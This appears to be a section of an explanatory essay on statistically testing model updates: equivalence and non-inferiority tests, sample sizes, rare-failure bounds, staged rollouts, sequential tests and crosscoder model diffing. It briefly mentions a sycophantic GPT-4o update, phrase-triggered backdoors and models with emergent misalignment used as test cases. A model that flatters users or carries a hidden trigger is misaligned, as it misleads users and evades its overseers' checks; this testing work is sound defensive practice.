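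A missing measurement should count as a failed test. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) applies this rule to releases of new versions of a small model. A missing result blocks the release, as does a drop in accuracy of more than five points on the test for any earlier release or more than two points on a fixed set of general tasks. This rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had included sycophancy among the required tests.

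### Keeping the comparison fixed

The company should save the old version's parameters, code, settings and answers. Customers of a hosted model can save only the answers, and must do so before the vendor retires the model.

The grader must also stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced language models that grade answers with other versions from the same families. This flipped more grades than running the same grader twice, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. If the company needs a new grader, it should regrade the old model's saved answers with that grader.

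A small change in the scoring rule can affect a metric more than the update does. In one of Singh's experiments, a model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent when a different rule extracted the final answers from the same text. The first rule was stricter and had rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. Singh also had to discard 36 published comparisons because the two versions had answered different questions.

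The new version tested must be the exact copy the company will release. Singh compressed four models with two 4-bit methods and changed only the random sample of text used for calibration. In five of eight comparisons, this changed which method scored higher. A successful test of one compressed copy is therefore weak evidence about another copy made with the same method.

### Two one-sided tests

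The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. If Δ is the true difference in accuracy between the new and old versions and m is the margin, the tests try to reject two hypotheses:

H₁: Δ ≤ −m (the new version is worse by at least the margin)

H₂: Δ ≥ m (the new version is better by at least the margin)

If the developer can reject both hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail. A version whose true difference is outside the margin can be outside on only one side, so its chance of passing is still at most 5 per cent.

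A developer who would welcome any improvement needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts it for test items that come in related groups.

When both versions answer the same n questions, the 90 per cent interval is approximately:

d ± 1.645 × √(f / n)

Here d is the measured difference and f is the share of results that flipped. In the example with 60 gains and 60 losses among 1,000 questions, d is zero and f is 0.12, so the interval is plus or minus 1.8 points. The new version meets a margin of two points but not one. Failing the one-point test means only that the test was too small to rule out a one-point change in accuracy, not that such a change occurred.

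The two-point result was also lucky. If the new version had answered three fewer questions correctly, the interval would have extended below −2 and the test would have failed. With this many questions and flips, a version with unchanged true accuracy would pass only about one time in seven.

The result is clearer for the limit on negative flips. Sixty in 1,000 is 6 per cent, twice the 3 per cent limit, and sampling error is too small to explain the excess. To show that the true rate was below 3 per cent, the company would need to see no more than about 20 negative flips in 1,000.

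A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of ten points. The difference between the languages was significant for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

Many tests will give no clear answer, and developers should report these as inconclusive, a third verdict alongside pass and fail. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that must succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. If the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate is 79 to 96 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, 100 runs are still too few, but with 200 the interval starts at 85.3 per cent and the agent passes.

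Most published comparisons of compressed models are inconclusive. With a two-point margin, Singh found neither equivalence nor a significant difference in 69 per cent of the older comparisons and 78 per cent of the newer ones. Singh could establish equivalence for only 4.9 per cent of the older comparisons and 17.2 per cent of the newer ones. Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence state the margin, run the paired test, report flips alongside the change in accuracy, compare the number of questions with the number required, and publish the result for each question.

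### Subgroups and rare failures

A subgroup needs about as many questions as a whole test, because the precision depends on the number of questions and not on the size of the group. If the true difference is zero, the number required for an 80 per cent chance of passing is:

n = f × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The value 1.282 corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of failing each of the two tests. With 12 per cent flips and a margin of two points, n is about 2,600 questions. Singh's formula gives 1,855 for the same case because it allows a 20 per cent chance of failing each test. The new version must pass both tests, so its chance of success with 1,855 questions is only about 60 per cent. If the new version is one point worse, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 7,400 questions.

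If one question in 20 is in Welsh, a random sample would need 52,000 questions to include 2,600 Welsh ones, so the company would do better to collect Welsh questions separately. With only 50 Welsh questions, the interval would extend about eight points either side of the estimate, far too wide for a two-point margin. If the company cannot find 2,600, it could accept a margin of five points, which needs about 410 questions, or keep the old version for Welsh speakers.

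The number of questions a test needs depends on the flip rate, not directly on how hard the questions are. In Singh's data, the typical flip rate was 4.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 14 per cent on MMLU. A developer therefore needs about three times as many questions from MMLU as from GPQA, even though the models scored higher on MMLU.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit on p of about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. To rule out a privacy leak rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, the company needs 30,000 conversations without a leak. If it finds one leak, it needs about 47,000 conversations in total with no further leaks. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent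 Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports an upper limit of 0.092 per cent after 4,000 simulated trials without a harmful release. This is slightly above 3/4,000, or 0.075 per cent, because the paper uses a two-sided interval.

The trials must be independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 versions of ten prompts would not be enough. Testers can find a fault much sooner by trying to provoke it, but if they find none, they cannot use that result to estimate the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

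### Many limits at once

Zhang and colleagues simulated releasing an update unless a test shows significant harm, a tempting rule when there are many limits to check. The simulated update improved 31 subgroups by eight points but made one other subgroup 2.2 points worse, just beyond its two-point limit. Each subgroup had 512 test items.

| Rule for releasing the update | Harmful update released (%) |
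|---|---|
| No subgroup shows significant harm | 99.7 |
| Every measured difference is within its limit | 40.9 |
| Every subgroup passes a non-inferiority test | 2.6 |

The first rule is more likely to miss real harm as the number of subgroups grows, because avoiding false alarms among 32 tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each. The second rule does not account for sampling error, and neither does the release rule in *The Frontier Must Grow* when it applies its limits on lost accuracy.

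The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. An update that is harmful in any subgroup can be released only if it passes the test for that subgroup, and the chance of this is at most 5 per cent however many other tests there are.

But a harmless update also has to pass every test. If each of ten tests has an 80 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is only 11 per cent. Raising that combined chance to about 90 per cent takes some 5,300 questions per subgroup instead of 2,600. A company that cannot test that many questions should set strict limits only where a loss would do serious harm.

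Developers need to correct their significance level when they test many candidate versions and release any that passes. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates at the 5 per cent level and released one in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the 5 per cent among the candidates reduced this to 3.0 per cent. Developers can also use separate data to choose one candidate, then test only that one.

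Zhang and colleagues keep the old version if an update does not pass. In their experiments with small networks that read handwritten digits, no update passed, even after further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a limit of three points. Their method assumed nothing about the flip rate, so it allowed for an error of about 41 points. To pass, a new version would have had to score 38 points higher on every digit, which was impossible because the old networks were already about 95 per cent accurate.

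Keeping the old version is a sensible default only if it is still available and not faulty. Small permitted losses can add up over successive updates, so the company should keep the original as a second reference.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a small random share of users gets the new version first while the others keep the old one. This tests the real servers, prompts and settings on the requests people send. Because both versions run at the same time, a change in the service is less likely to be mistaken for a difference between models. Neither Xu and Wu nor Toloka could rule out that possibility.

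A service that receives ten million requests a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version gets 100,000 trials daily. A day without a failure would put an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, provided that the requests are independent and the company recognises every failure.

Both conditions are hard to meet. One user's requests are related, and Claude's misrouted messages were concentrated among certain users, so the company should assign and compare users rather than single requests. GPT-4o's A/B test on real users showed that recognising failures is even harder. A rollout could have exposed the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning only if it had included enough sessions resumed after an hour and staff had measured forgetfulness or repetition.

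Staff will want to check the results every day, but repeating a standard significance test produces too many false alarms. The test by Richter and colleagues avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets, starting with a notional stake of 1. After each batch of answers, the stake grows if a small neural network can tell the two versions' scores apart. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check.

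Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in small steps. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. In a separate translation experiment, about 100 answers were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

Such a test suits a rollout because it can stop a bad update early. But as with other significance tests, the absence of an alarm does not show that the two versions are equivalent. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates.

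A rollout exposes real people to any harm the new version causes, so the company should first test for severe failures such as privacy leaks. It can also send copies of real requests to the new version without showing anyone the answers. This reveals flips, format errors and costs at no risk to users, but it doesn't show how people respond to the new answers or how a conversation would continue.

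### Comparing the models' internals

All these tests depend on someone choosing the right inputs and measures. Model diffing instead compares the internal activity of the two versions. One common tool, the crosscoder, is a small network that learns to describe that activity with a set of features shared by both models, each of which may correspond to a topic or a habit. A feature that is active in only one model is a clue to what has changed.

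*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that model diffing can find differences that nobody thought to test for. Earlier work had shown its practical value only for comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version. The paper extends it to models with different architectures by reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. This could help developers who replace a model with one from another family.

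Many updates change a model only narrowly, and ordinary crosscoders do not handle these well. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train the crosscoder to prioritise features that differ between the versions. They tested it on ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including some that had learned false facts and some with emergent misalignment. It reliably found features that caused the new behaviour, and the researchers could use those features to reduce that behaviour. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders, an older tool for breaking internal activity into features, but only matched methods that do not use sparse autoencoders.

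These experiments were easier than checking a real update in one respect, because the researchers had altered the models themselves and knew what to look for. A commercial update may combine hundreds of changes, most of them intended, and someone must decide which of the resulting features matter. Customers of a hosted model cannot use the method because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

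Model diffing also cannot show that behaviour is preserved. A crosscoder only approximates the activity it describes, so it may miss a change, and a feature that differs between the versions may have no effect on their answers. At present, model diffing is most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, if a new feature seems to respond to customers' personal details, the company can write prompts with such details and compare the two versions' answers.
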